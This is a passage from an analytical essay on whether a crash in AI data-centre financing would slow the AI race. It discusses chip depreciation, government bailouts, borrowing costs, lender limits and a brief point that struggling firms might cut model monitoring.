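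Unlike cables, chips wear out within years, so a long slump would eventually leave fewer working chips. But the buildings, grid connections and power plants would last much longer. If investors returned five years later, the next build-up could be faster because companies could put new chips in existing buildings instead of waiting two years for new sites.

### Would a crash end the AI race?

A crash would probably help the richest companies gain ground, because they could buy chips and hire researchers from bankrupt rivals. Fewer competitors might make the race safer, since in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms put more of their resources into safety when fewer of them compete. Governments would also have fewer companies to regulate. But the survivors might have more political influence, as Korb feared the merged arms makers would.

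The American government might also rescue failing companies. In November 2025, after an OpenAI executive suggested a government backstop for AI borrowing, David Sacks said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that other American developers would replace any that failed. The government would find it harder to refuse a rescue if the losses spread to banks and insurers.

Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, warns that separate deals often depend on the same customer. Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* describes a model by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su of how losses might spread between companies. When they prevented this spread among key companies in the model, total private losses in a downturn fell by roughly 30%. They did not estimate how likely such a downturn is, and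 they found that lenders' existing loans have substantial protection.

A rescue could restart the race, particularly if officials feared that China would catch up while American companies were short of money. China's state banks and funds could keep lending through an American crash. But a rescue would give the US government leverage. In 2009 it made General Motors and Chrysler restructure in return for aid, and it could require AI companies to accept limits on research.

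The strongest argument that a crash would slow the build-up is that the largest training runs need ever larger clusters of new chips. Chips scattered among bankrupt owners are a poor substitute for a single large site, and companies may be unable to finance new clusters. Borrowing has already become more expensive. Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 people involved in data-centre financing, and all said raising money had become much harder within months. Yields on the highest-rated data-centre bonds rose from under 5% in early 2026 to about 7% by November, and at least 18 riskier deals paid more than 10%.

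Higher interest rates alone would not stop many projects. Suppose a company borrows $30 billion of the $50 billion it needs to build a site, which is close to the 60% share of debt in Van Nieuwerburgh and Su's model. If the whole site wears out over five years, it costs $10 billion a year plus interest. Raising the interest rate from 5% to 11% increases the yearly cost by about 16%, from $11.5 billion to $13.3 billion. A developer that expected large profits would still build. But if lenders refused altogether, the company would have only its own $20 billion and could build a site less than half the size.

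Lenders may be close to refusing some borrowers. One large European bank told Bloomberg that it had almost reached the limit of what it could lend to the sector. A refusal would hurt CoreWeave, and companies such as OpenAI that depend on borrowing by Oracle or SoftBank, much more than it would hurt Google or Meta, which can pay for a lot of construction out of profits. Investors have so far charged the biggest technology companies only slightly more to borrow. A crash would therefore be more likely to slow the largest training runs for a few years than to end them, unless it also destroyed the profits of the richest companies.

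A market crash could also make the remaining AI work less safe. A company running out of money would be tempted to cut back on monitoring its models, because monitoring takes a lot of compute. Developers might release models sooner to bring in revenue. A planned slowdown could protect spending on safety, but a crash would have nobody in charge to do that.

Governments hoping to use a crash to reach an agreement would have to act early. Hughes's offer of November 1921 worked because the American battleships he was giving up were already under construction. If investors had already cancelled America's next data centres, China would have little reason to give up anything in exchange.
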